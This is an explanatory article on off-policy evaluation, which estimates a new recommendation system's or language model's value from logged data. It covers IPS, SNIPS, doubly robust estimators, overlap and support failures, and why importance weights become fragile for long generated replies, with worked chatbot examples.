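# When Off-Policy Evaluation Fails: Judging New AI Systems from Logged Data

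## What does off-policy evaluation estimate, and what must be true for it to work?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that use records from one decision-making system to estimate how well a different one would perform. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a "policy" is a rule, often partly random, for choosing an action in a given situation. Data are "off-policy" when they come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Websites use these methods to screen new advertising and recommendation systems before visitors see them, and researchers now apply them to language models. Medical statisticians use closely related methods to compare treatment rules.

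The usual alternative is a live experiment, which gives the new system to a share of real users. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the drawbacks of these experiments at Microsoft's Bing search engine. Engineers must fully build the new version before testing it, a trial typically runs for a couple of months, and the volume of traffic limits how many trials can run. Real users are also exposed to the new version even if it is poor. Meanwhile, the company already has a large archive of what the old system did and how people responded, which it would like to use.

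### The terms

The archive is the *log*. Each record holds a prompt, the output the system returned, the system's probability of returning that output, and a grade. The grade is a number, which can represent a click, a thumbs-up, a test result or an expert's judgement. The system that produced the outputs, together with its settings, is the *logging policy*, and the new system being assessed is the *target policy*. The same language model counts as a different policy if it is given different standing instructions or a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words).

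The quantity to estimate is the *policy value*, the average grade that a system would receive over a stated population of prompts. Write x for a prompt, y for an output, g for its grade, and π(y|x) for the probability that the target policy π gives output y to prompt x. Then

V(π) = E(g), with x drawn from the prompt population and y drawn from π(y|x),

where E stands for the average over all such draws.

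The *propensity* of a logged output is the probability π₀(y|x) with which the logging policy π₀ gave it. Dividing the target policy's probability of the same output by that propensity gives the *importance weight*:

w = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

An output that the new system would give three times as often as the old one has a weight of 3. Much of the literature calls prompts "contexts", outputs "actions" and grades "rewards". *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) lists "behavior policy" among the synonyms for the logging policy and "evaluation policy" among those for the target policy.

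### From the logged average to a weighted one

Unlike ordinary test data, a log contains a grade only for the output that the old system gave to each prompt. If the new system would have replied differently, the log has no grade for that reply.

For example, a chatbot's log might hold 1,000 records. The chatbot gave a short answer in 900 of them, and graders marked 540 of those (60%) as good. It gave a long answer in the other 100, and graders marked 80 of those (80%) as good. The developers are considering a new version that would give short answers 10% of the time and long ones 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that "short" and "long" are the only possible outputs and that each version picks between them at random, with odds that don't depend on the prompt.

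If a good answer counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the logged grades average 620/1,000, or 0.62. That is a sound estimate of the old version's value, but the developers asked about the new version, whose value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78. Collecting a million more records from the old version would only make the estimate of the old version's value more precise. The same problem applies to agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls direct averaging over logged runs "severely biased" as an estimate for a different agent.

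Developers want to know how a system will do after they change its model. Bottou and colleagues ask how it would have done during the logging period if the new model had already been in place. This question is easier to answer because the prompts, users and graders are the ones in the log, and only the model differs.

The probability of a record is the probability p(x) that prompt x arrives, times the probability that the system replies with output y, times the probability q(g|x,y) that the output gets grade g.

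Under the old system: p(x) × π₀(y|x) × q(g|x,y)

Under the new system: p(x) × π(y|x) × q(g|x,y)

Dividing the new system's product by the old system's cancels p and q and leaves the importance weight w. Multiplying each logged grade by its weight therefore turns an average over the old system's records into an average over the new system's:

V(π) = E(w × g) under the logging policy ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

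The expression on the right, a plain average over the n records in the log, is *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. Bottou and colleagues stress that the analyst needs the probabilities only for the part of the process that changed, and doesn't have to model where prompts come from or how graders decide.

In the example, a short answer has weight 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and a long one has weight 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 540 good short answers contribute 60 and the 80 good long ones contribute 720, so IPS gives 780/1,000 = 0.78, the correct value.

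### Three other estimators

Unlike a real log, the log in the example contains exactly as many long answers as the old version's odds would predict. Suppose chance had produced 90 long answers instead of 100, an ordinary fluctuation for a sample of this size, and the shares of good answers stayed the same. IPS would then give 0.71. The estimate would be seven points lower, even though the new version hadn't changed, because the log would contain ten fewer long answers, each with weight 9.

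*Self-normalised IPS*, or SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Correct weights average 1 in the long run, but in the log with 90 long answers they average only 0.91. SNIPS divides the estimate by that average, which brings it back to 0.78. Like IPS, SNIPS needs correct propensities and a log that covers what the target policy does. Its estimates are steadier than those of IPS but slightly biased, and the bias shrinks as the log grows. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed SNIPS for systems that learn from logged feedback, and it became a standard tool. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that subtracting a well-chosen constant from every grade before weighting, and adding it back afterwards,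 does at least as well as SNIPS once the log is large. It also finds that the difference is negligible when the two policies are close.

The *direct method* leaves the weights out altogether. An analyst fits a model ĝ(x,y) that predicts the grade of any output to any prompt, and averages its predictions over what the target policy would say. Writing ĝ(x,π) for the average predicted grade of the target policy's outputs to prompt x,

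direct method = (1/n) Σᵢ ĝ(xᵢ, π)

The method works only if its predictions are right, on average, for the target policy's outputs. In the example, a model that predicts 0.6 for short answers and 0.8 for long ones yields 0.78, while a crude one that predicts 0.62 for everything yields 0.62. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that people usually fit such models without regard to the target policy, so a model may be accurate where the log is dense and poor where the new system would operate. The log has nine short answers for every long one, so a learning algorithm that has to trade errors on short answers against errors on long ones will fit the short answers better.

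The *doubly robust estimator* adds a correction to the direct method. It takes the prediction errors on the logged outputs, weights them as IPS would, and adds their average:

doubly robust = (1/n) Σᵢ ĝ(xᵢ, π) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ))

The doubly robust estimator needs either the predictions or the propensities to be correct, but not both. In this example, correct propensities make up for the crude model's errors. The model slightly overrates the 900 short answers, where its errors sum to −18, and underrates the 100 long ones, where they sum to +18. Weighting these sums by 1/9 and 9 gives −2 and +162, so the correction is 160/1,000 = 0.16 and the estimate is 0.62 + 0.16 = 0.78. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors within each group would have summed to zero, making the correction zero whatever the weights. When both are somewhat wrong, the estimate is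 no longer guaranteed to be correct.

Choosing among the four methods is largely a matter of which error to risk. *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, a set of lecture slides by Wang, describes the direct method as stable but often biased, and IPS as unbiased but highly variable when weights are large. Practitioners therefore cap or discard extreme weights, which they call clipping, and monitor the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the log. Wang also reports a theoretical limit, worked out with Alekh Agarwal and Miroslav Dudík. If an analyst assumes only that grades stay within bounds, and prompts are varied enough, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor. Any larger improvement requires assumptions about how grades depend on outputs, and those assumptions can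 be wrong.

### From household surveys to language models

In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the same weighting idea as a way to estimate population totals from surveys in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. If a survey reaches one city household in ten and one rural household in a hundred, dividing each response by its chance of selection makes each city household count for ten and each rural household for a hundred. IPS is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applied to outputs instead of households. Jeunen and Gupta note that SNIPS corresponds to a later variant by Jaroslav Hájek.

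Around 2010, researchers at internet companies took up the method for what they called contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees some context, picks one action from a set, and learns the reward of that action only. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used visits to Yahoo!'s front page for which the logging policy had picked a news article uniformly at random. The paper assessed a new algorithm by keeping only the visits where the algorithm would have picked the same article. With K articles to choose from, each visit had a 1/K chance of being kept regardless of its content, so the kept visits had the same distribution as a live run of the new algorithm. For a fixed algorithm, the average click rate over the kept visits is SNIPS in its simplest form, with a weight of K for a match and 0 for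 a mismatch.

Other companies' logs were harder to use. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) used records from an online advertising company that had neither deliberately randomised its choice of advertisement nor recorded the probability of each choice. They had to estimate those probabilities, or propensities, afterwards. Dudík and colleagues then adopted the doubly robust estimator, which medical statisticians were already using to compare treatment rules.

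Language models fit the same framework, with a prompt as the context and a whole reply as the action. In advertising or medicine, the analyst cannot find out what would have happened under another choice, because the visitor has left or the patient has had the other treatment. A language model, however, can answer a stored prompt again at any time. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) notes that generating text is cheap, while grading it is expensive if the grades that count come from human experts or from what users do later. The paper distinguishes three methods. The first uses the log alone, with IPS or SNIPS. The second draws fresh outputs from the new model and predicts their grades, often with a judge model, which is a language model that grades outputs as a cheaper substitute for the expert. The third combines the two, as the doubly robust estimator does.

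Fresh outputs also change the direct method's formula. The analyst cannot sum over every possible reply, so they draw N replies from the new model and average their predicted grades. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this form for both the direct method and the doubly robust estimator. In its setting, the few human grades available are for an earlier model's replies, because annotation lags behind new releases. The log is worth keeping for those old grades. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) splits the problem into finding out what a model would have written and finding out how that text should score. Replaying the stored prompts can settle only the first.

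Generating new outputs is not always easy. An agent that books travel or edits a live database can rerun its work only in the real environment or a faithful copy of it. Many commercial models also do not provide the probabilities of their outputs, as Xiang and colleagues point out, and an analyst cannot compute importance weights without these probabilities.

### The conditions for a valid estimate

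Each condition for IPS corresponds to a step in its derivation. The weight divides by the propensity, so the propensity must be correct and above zero. The factors p and q cancelled because they were the same under both systems, so the prompts and the grading must not have changed. The three-factor product is complete only if nothing unrecorded affects both the grade and the choice of system or output.

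| Condition | What happens when it fails | Can the log reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Support and adequate overlap: the log had a real chance of containing what the target policy would say | The estimate leaves out part of the new system's behaviour, or hangs on a handful of records | Largely, if the analyst has both policies' probabilities |
| Correct propensities | Every weight built on a wrong propensity is wrong | Partly: correct weights average about 1 |
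| No confounding | The system gets credit or blame for a difference between users | No |
| Stable prompts and users | The estimate describes a population that the new system will not meet | Partly: changes during the logging period show, later ones do not |
| Grades with one fixed meaning | The average mixes scores from different scales | Seldom, without grading old outputs again |

The support condition, as Dudík and colleagues state it, is that the logging policy must have given some probability to every action the target policy might take. A logging chatbot that always returns its most probable answer violates this condition for any other answer the target policy might give, which is why Bottou and colleagues conclude that the data must come from a system with deliberate randomness. Meeting the condition does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues,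 the target policy recommended the ten best of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly among all 10,000. But the concentrated policy could show an item that mattered only if its noisy rankings had picked that item out, so concentrating risks leaving out relevant items.

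When a propensity is small, even a small error in it can cause a large error in the IPS estimate. Strehl and colleagues give a case in which every reward is 1 and the estimate is off by the error in the propensity divided by the recorded propensity. If the true propensity is 0.06 and the log has 0.05, IPS returns 1.2 for a system that cannot score above 1. Similarly, in the chatbot example, IPS would return 0.43 if the log had recorded the probability of a long answer as 20% instead of 10%, and of a short one as 80%. The average weight would then be 0.56, well below 1, so an analyst who checked it would know that something was wrong.

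No such signal exists for confounding. The no-confounding condition holds automatically when the logging policy draws its outputs at random using only information in the log, as Douglas and colleagues observe of the systems they design. It fails when something outside the log influences the choice. Wang mentions human operators who overrule a recommendation system. Jin and Syrgkanis describe readers who like concise prose, pick a model known for it, and rate its summaries more favourably than other readers would. Because the log does not contain the confounding variable, no calculation on the log can rule confounding out. An experiment that assigns models to users at random can, because the assignment does not depend on users' tastes.

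Papers often mention stability only briefly. Dudík and colleagues assume that the distribution of rewards for a given context and action does not change over time, and Douglas and colleagues assume the same of the distribution of contexts. These assumptions are mild for a recommendation log that covers a few weeks. They are stronger for a team that reuses last year's expert grades to assess this year's model, since both the users and the grading instructions may have changed. Jin and Syrgkanis explicitly state two separate requirements. The log and the experiment must measure the same outcome, and the experiment's prompts must come from the population the team wants to learn about. Timestamps in the log can reveal a shift in prompts during logging. Detecting a later shift requires a fresh sample of prompts, and the clearest way to detect a change in what "good" means is to have graders rescore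 some of the old outputs.

All the formulas also assume that the grade of an output depends only on that output and its prompt. Douglas and colleagues call this consistency and note that it can fail on pages that show several recommendations at once, or on social platforms where one user's experience affects another's. Conversations are also difficult to evaluate this way because a user's second message depends on the first reply, so a new chatbot would have received different second messages from the ones in the log. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their results to single exchanges because, over several turns, unrecorded traits of the user can influence what the model writes.

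## What goes wrong when the log rarely or never contains what the new system would say?

If the log contains only a few outputs of the kind the new system would give, the estimate is right on average over many possible logs but can be far off for the one log the team has. This problem is called weak overlap, and collecting more data fixes it. If the old system had no chance of giving those outputs, the problem is called missing support, and it biases the estimate by an amount that stays the same however large the log grows.

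### Weak overlap and the effective sample size

In the chatbot example, the 100 long answers have a weight of 9 each and the 900 short ones 1/9 each, so a tenth of the records supplies nine tenths of the total weight. The *effective sample size*, or ESS, puts a number on this concentration:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 8,111, so the ESS is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123. The 1,000 records therefore give roughly as much information about the new version as 123 equally weighted ones would.

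The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays by chance, support this. SNIPS has a standard error of 0.036 on the 1,000 logged records, about the same as the 0.037 that a live test of the new version on 123 prompts would have. Plain IPS has a larger standard error, 0.077, because chance variation in the number of long answers also affects its estimate.

The ESS falls quickly as long answers become rarer in the log:

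| Old version's chance of a long answer | Long answers expected in 1,000 records | Weight of each | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 123 |
| 1% | 10 | 90 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 900 | 1.2 |

The support condition holds in all three rows. But when the old system writes long answers only 0.1% of the time, a log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none, and IPS then returns 0.06 for a system whose true value is 0.78. With exactly one long answer in the log, IPS returns 0.96 if that answer received a good grade and 0.06 if it didn't. A million records would contain about 1,000 long answers and bring the ESS to around 1,200. Weights become far more extreme when the outputs are whole texts instead of two categories.

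### Capping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap itself. A small cap reduces variance but introduces bias, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*. With a cap of 3, the 80 good long answers in the original log contribute 240 instead of 720, and the IPS estimate drops from 0.78 to 0.30. Its standard error also drops, from 0.077 to 0.025, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is wrong by 0.48. If the cap stayed at 3, a larger log would shrink the standard error further, but the estimate would stay near 0.30.

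Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights, as SNIPS does, gives 300/400 = 0.75. This is the value of a chatbot that gives long answers 75% of the time instead of 90%. The estimate is close to the true value here only because short and long answers don't differ much in quality.

Some bias can still be worth accepting when weights are extreme. In the bottom row of the table, IPS has a standard error of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who ignored long answers would get about 0.06 every time, which is off by 0.72 and so slightly more accurate on this measure. Douglas and colleagues show that leaving rare outputs out of a log can lower the total error in this way. They also warn against pursuing this reduction for its own sake, because an estimate that ignores what the target policy does contains no information about how good that policy is.

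When propensities are estimated, the largest weights are often the least trustworthy. On KuaiRec, a public dataset for testing recommendation systems, Zhang and colleagues found that the items appearing least often had the lowest and most uncertain estimated propensities. Their method adjusts each weight according to the uncertainty in its propensity, instead of capping all weights at the same value.

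### Weighting a summary of the output

Another way to keep the weights from getting very large is to base them on a summary of the output. The new system may be a thousand times more likely than the old one to produce a long answer with a particular wording, even if graders would give the same score to a long answer worded differently. *Marginalised IPS* divides the target policy's probability of giving an output with a certain summary by the logging policy's probability of doing so. In a recommendation system, the summary might be the item's category. In the chatbot example, "short" and "long" are in effect summaries of many possible texts.

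Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that this method requires the output for a given prompt to affect the grade only through the summary. Suppose that half of the old version's long answers contained worked steps and the other half were padded, and that graders approved 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, which gives the 80% average in the log. If 80% of the new version's long answers were padded, graders would approve only 74% of them, and the new version's true value would be 0.73. Weighting by length alone would still give an estimate of 0.78.

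Taufiq and colleagues weight the grade itself. The weight for a grade g is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. They prove that, when these weights are known, the estimator's variance is no higher than that of IPS or marginalised IPS. The estimator also doesn't need the assumption about summaries. In the chatbot example, a good grade would have a weight of 0.78/0.62, or 1.26, and the standard error would fall from 0.077 to 0.019.

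But 0.78 is the number the analyst is trying to find, so in practice the weight for a grade has to be estimated from data, as the average ordinary importance weight among records with that grade. If the analyst computes this average on the same log, good answers get a weight of (540 × 1/9 + 80 × 9)/620 = 1.26, and multiplying by the 620 good answers gives back the IPS estimate exactly, with all of its variance. Taufiq and colleagues instead learn the weights from a separate training set, using a regression that predicts the ordinary weight from the grade. They show that the extra bias becomes negligible as the regression becomes accurate. The gain should therefore be larger when grades take many values and a smooth curve can pool information across them than when a grade is simply good or bad. Their method also assumes ordinary support, so it doesn't help with outputs the old system could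 not have given.

### What missing support does to the estimate

Now suppose the old chatbot always gave short answers. The log has 1,000 of them, and graders marked 600 as good. Each answer has a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1. IPS returns 600 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.06. SNIPS divides this by the average weight of 0.1 and returns 0.60. The true value is still 0.78, but the log is equally consistent with any value between 0.06 and 0.96.

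Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula for the error in IPS. Let U(x) be the set of outputs that the logging policy could not give to prompt x, and ḡ(x,y) the true average grade of output y. Then

bias of IPS = −E[ Σ π(y|x) ḡ(x,y) ], summing over the outputs y in U(x)

In the example, the bias is −0.9 × 0.8 = −0.72. The formula doesn't include the number of records, so a larger log doesn't change the bias.

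IPS in effect gives every missing output a grade of 0, so the direction of the error depends on where 0 falls on the grading scale. If graders had recorded good answers as 0 and bad ones as −1, IPS would return −0.04, which corresponds to 0.96 on the original scale. The new version would then look excellent instead of terrible, even though the answers and judgements were the same. The error can also reverse a comparison between candidates. Sachdeva and colleagues describe two policies with true values of −0.1 and −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 0. If the worse policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported outputs, IPS can make it look as good as the better one, even with unlimited data.

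SNIPS avoids this dependence on the scale, but its 0.60 is the value of a version of the new system that gives only short answers. The doubly robust estimator relies on its grade predictions wherever the log has no data. *DOLCE* (Tamano and Nojima, 2025) gives the estimator's bias under missing support as the average prediction error on the unsupported outputs, weighted by how often the target policy gives them. A model trained only on short answers might predict 0.60 for long ones too. The doubly robust estimate would then be 0.60, with a bias of 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.18, and correct propensities would not reduce it.

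### Reporting a range

An analyst who doesn't want to guess can report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the policy value into a part that the log can determine and a part that it cannot. In the example,

V(π) = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × (average grade of long answers)

The first term is 0.06. The average grade of long answers is between 0 and 1, so V(π) is between 0.06 and 0.96. Statisticians call such limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. With grades from 0 to 1, the width of the range equals the probability that the target policy produces an unsupported output. If the new version gave long answers 5% of the time, the range would be 0.57 to 0.62, which might be narrow enough for a decision.

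Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that an output's average grade changes gradually from one prompt to a similar one. They set a limit, L, on how much that average can differ between two prompts per unit of distance between them. Suppose the old chatbot gave long answers to coding questions but never to mathematics questions. If long answers to one coding question average 0.8, a mathematics question lies 0.2 units away from it, and L is 0.5, then long answers to the mathematics question must average between 0.7 and 0.9. The log cannot establish the right value of L, so they recommend trying several to see how the conclusion depends on it. The analyst also has to choose a measure of distance that makes the assumption plausible. The approach cannot narrow the range for a chatbot that never gave long answers, because it needs some to start from.

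### Restricting the actions, extrapolating the grades or restricting the policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to missing support for teams that use a log to train a new system.

*Restricting the actions* means forbidding the new system from giving any output that the old one could not give, and rescaling its remaining probabilities to sum to 1. IPS then gives an unbiased estimate of the restricted system's value, rather than the original new system's. The new chatbot could give only short answers, and its value would be 0.60. The running system would also have to check every output against the old policy and, after several generations of retraining, against all the earlier policies too.

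*Extrapolating the grades* leaves the new system unchanged and fills in the missing grades. A cautious analyst assumes the lowest possible grade, which gives 0.06 in the example. A regression model can instead predict the missing grades, as in the direct method, if the patterns in the log also hold outside it.

*Restricting the policies* means considering only candidates that put at most a chosen share κ of their probability on unsupported outputs. With κ = 0.1, the team would reject the version that gives 90% long answers but could consider one that gives 10%, whose value must lie between 0.54 and 0.64. This approach assumes that a good enough candidate exists close to the old system. The limit is easy to enforce because a team can estimate a candidate's unsupported share from the logged propensities alone. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this share and the expected average weight add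 up to 1. For the version that gives 90% long answers, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

They tested all three on image-classification and credit-card data, after setting every logging probability below 1% to zero. Restricting the actions performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Extrapolation by regression and the doubly robust method did well with a good grade model but got worse as the researchers hid input features from that model. The paper recommends restricting the policies, which did consistently well and needs no grade model. These experiments measured the quality of the systems that each method produced. A team that has already built its new system and wants to know its value can get a single number only from extrapolation, because the two restrictions change the system or rule it out.

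A related approach defines the target relative to the logging policy, for example by doubling the odds of a long answer. With the original log, that would raise the share of long answers from 10% to 18%. If the old system never gave long answers, the odds would stay at zero, so the new target stays within the support. *DOLCE* notes that such methods can be useful but do not evaluate the original target policy.

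### Why recording more details can weaken overlap

When nobody randomised the choice between two systems, analysts often try to rule out confounding by recording more about each user and prompt. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this makes overlap harder to achieve. The more analysts record, the more accurately those details predict which system handled a request, and a near-perfect prediction means a propensity close to 0 or 1.

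Suppose two chatbots handle equal numbers of requests, and the log records several independent yes-or-no traits of each user. Each trait is present in 60% of the first chatbot's users and 40% of the second's. A user with one of these traits has a 60% chance of having used the first chatbot. With six traits the chance is 92% (odds of 1.5⁶ to 1), and with twenty it is 99.97%, so the log will contain almost no users with all twenty traits who chose the second chatbot.

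Analysts commonly assume *strict overlap*, meaning that every propensity lies between some η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this limits the total difference between the two groups of users, regardless of how many details the log contains. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more easily data can tell two groups apart. For groups of equal size it can be at most

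(1 − 2η) × ln((1 − η)/η)

which is about 1.76 for η = 0.1. If the log has 1,000 details, each can add only a thousandth of that on average, so the groups must be nearly identical in most respects. The theory also suggests a test: under strict overlap with η = 0.1, no classifier can guess which system handled a request more than 90% of the time.

The problem is milder if the choice of system depends on only a few details. If a router (software that sends each prompt to one of several models) uses only the prompt's length and the time of day, overlap in length and time is enough. When a system draws its outputs at random and records the probabilities, the analyst can use those probabilities directly, and extra details about users don't make the problem worse.

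### Logs from deterministic systems

A deterministic system always gives the same output to the same prompt, so every other output has no support in the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) reports that large industrial systems are often deterministic, because choosing randomly among so many possible actions is inefficient and risky. In the paper's small example, a system always shows three items in the same order. There are six possible orders, so five of the six weights are undefined.

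Some methods get around this by using another source of variation. Tanaka and colleagues use the unpredictability of users' clicks. If a user has a 20% chance of clicking an item under the old ranking and a 48% chance under the new one, a click on that item gets a weight of 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if every item users might click under the new ranking also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if outcomes after a click, such as purchases, don't depend on the other items shown. The analyst must also estimate the ratios of click probabilities well. An item that the old system never displayed had no chance of a click, so the method cannot recover its value.

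*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) compares cases that fell just on either side of a decision boundary. Suppose a router sends prompts with a difficulty score above 0.5 to a large model and the rest to a small one. Prompts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equally difficult but went to different models, so comparing their grades shows the effect of model choice at that difficulty. The result applies to all prompts only if the difference between the models is the same at every difficulty, which is unlikely if the large model helps most with hard questions. The comparison is safer for a target policy that moves the threshold only a little. Narita and colleagues applied the method to data from the online marketplace Mercari, which used a deterministic rule to decide who received a coupon. They predicted that offering coupons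 to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

Tamano and Nojima use earlier information about the same person. A doctor may never prescribe a drug to patients without symptoms, but some patients who had no symptoms last month have them now and receive it. Given only last month's information, a patient might or might not receive the drug, so weights based on that information can be finite. The method requires the current action to depend only on the current situation. It also requires a grade model that correctly predicts how grades differ between current situations for patients with the same history and treatment.

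### Exploration and the design of the log

The more dependable solution is to make the logging policy sometimes choose at random, which engineers call exploration. A chatbot that normally gives short answers could give a long one to a random 5% of prompts. The 1,000-record log would then have an ESS of about 62 for the new version, and IPS would be unbiased. The drawback is that some users would receive worse outputs than the system would otherwise have given them.

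Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, measured this trade-off in a simulation with ten possible actions. They study conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely outcomes designed to contain the true outcome a set share of the time. They varied the exploration floor, the minimum probability of every action, and recorded the lowest ESS of any action. They also recorded the regret, which is the average loss beyond what the best action for each situation would have incurred.

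| Exploration floor | Share of choices that the floors take up | Smallest ESS of any action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 40 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 222 | 0.199 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 1,062 | 0.910 |

Raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.05 multiplied the smallest effective sample size (ESS) by about 27 and the regret by about 23. Running for longer is a slower alternative to exploring more. At the lowest floor, sixteen times as many rounds reduced the error in one method's coverage (the share of outcomes inside its ranges) from 0.361 to 0.144, whereas raising the floor to 0.05 had reduced it to 0.020. Qiao and colleagues treat 0.01 as a practical reference point for their own setting and caution that it isn't a universal threshold.

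Exploration need not be uniform. Douglas and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly among all actions minimises the worst-case error of IPS when the team knows neither the target policy nor the likely grades. If it knows both, and a grade is either 0 or 1, the best logging policy for evaluation is

π₀(y|x) proportional to π(y|x) × √ḡ(x,y)

The square root appears because a record adds its full weight to the IPS sum if its grade is 1 and nothing if its grade is 0. Outputs that often succeed therefore contribute more of the variance, so logging them more often helps reduce it.

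In one of the paper's examples, one item succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy shows the better item 10% of the time. The best logging policy shows it 25% of the time. By the formula, the estimate from this log has about a quarter less variance than one from a live run of the target policy. Users in this example would also see better results during logging, with an average grade of 0.30 instead of 0.18.

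In practice, teams have only predictions of the grades. Douglas and colleagues show that treating noisy predictions as exact makes the estimate less accurate. They recommend pulling each prediction towards the average for its context, and pulling harder when the predictions are noisier. If a team expects to evaluate several candidates from one log, it replaces π in the formula with the square root of the average of the candidates' squared probabilities.

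They also simulated simpler logging rules for a target policy that chose at random, with equal probability, from the 200 items with the highest predicted grades out of 100,000. With 1,000 records, the most accurate of these rules chose in the same way from the top 181 items. A softmax rule, which gives every item some probability but strongly favours high predicted grades, had a mean squared error about 50 times larger even at its best setting. A rule that made each item's probability roughly proportional to its predicted grade was nearly as accurate as the top-181 rule and still gave every item some chance. With 100,000 records, the best cut-off rose to 249, because a larger log reduces variance but not the bias from omitted items.

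## Why are importance weights so fragile for generated text and agents?

In the chatbot example, the log had only two kinds of output. A real language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the number of possible replies is astronomical. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The importance weight of a reply with T tokens is therefore also a product:

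w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T, where r_t is the target policy's probability of token t divided by the logging policy's

Xiang and colleagues point out that small differences between token probabilities accumulate into weak overlap between whole replies. Suppose that at every position the old model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the new model chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each token's ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.2. A reply's weight is the product of its token ratios, so its log-weight is the sum of their logarithms, and if the tokens are independent, the variances add. For a reply of 200 tokens, the log-weight has a variance of about 200 × 0.2² = 8.

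When log-weights follow a normal distribution and the weights average 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is about n × e^(−variance). With a variance of 8, a log of 10,000 records has an ESS of about three. Half of the records have weights below 0.02, and on average the heaviest 1 in 430 records together supply half of the total weight. The exact figures vary in real text because two models agree almost completely on some tokens and differ sharply on others, but longer replies still tend to have more extreme weights.

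### How many records are enough?

The ESS depends on squared weights, so a few enormous weights can dominate it even if they almost never occur. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a threshold that is less sensitive to such weights. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two policies is the average log-weight over the outputs that the target policy would give:

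KL = E(log w), with y drawn from π(y|x)

The KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that IPS needs roughly e^KL records to be reliably accurate, and that SNIPS needs essentially the same number. KL divergence adds up over a reply's tokens, so the number of records needed grows exponentially with the reply's length.

| Tokens in the reply | Variance of the log-weight | Records needed per unit of ESS | e^KL |
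|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 8 | 2,981 | 55 |
| 500 | 20 | 485 million | 22,026 |

The threshold is only approximate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the full theorem also accounts for how much the log-weights fluctuate. For 200 tokens, they typically fluctuate by about 2.8 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the weight by about 17. The change from too few records to enough is therefore gradual, running from about 3 records to about 900.

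*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL threshold never exceeds the figure based on variance, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In the 200-token example, most logs of 10,000 records give a better estimate than an ESS of three suggests, because they contain none of the most extreme weights. But about 1.5% of such logs contain a record with a weight above 10,000. If that record has a grade of 1, it alone pushes the IPS estimate above 1.

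The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem. Xiang and colleagues prove that when nearly all the weights in a log are close to zero, the estimator's correction almost disappears. For example, suppose a judge model underrates every output by 0.2 and the weights in a particular log average 0.05. The correction is only 0.01, so the doubly robust estimate is still 0.19 too low.

### When token probabilities are zero, missing or wrong

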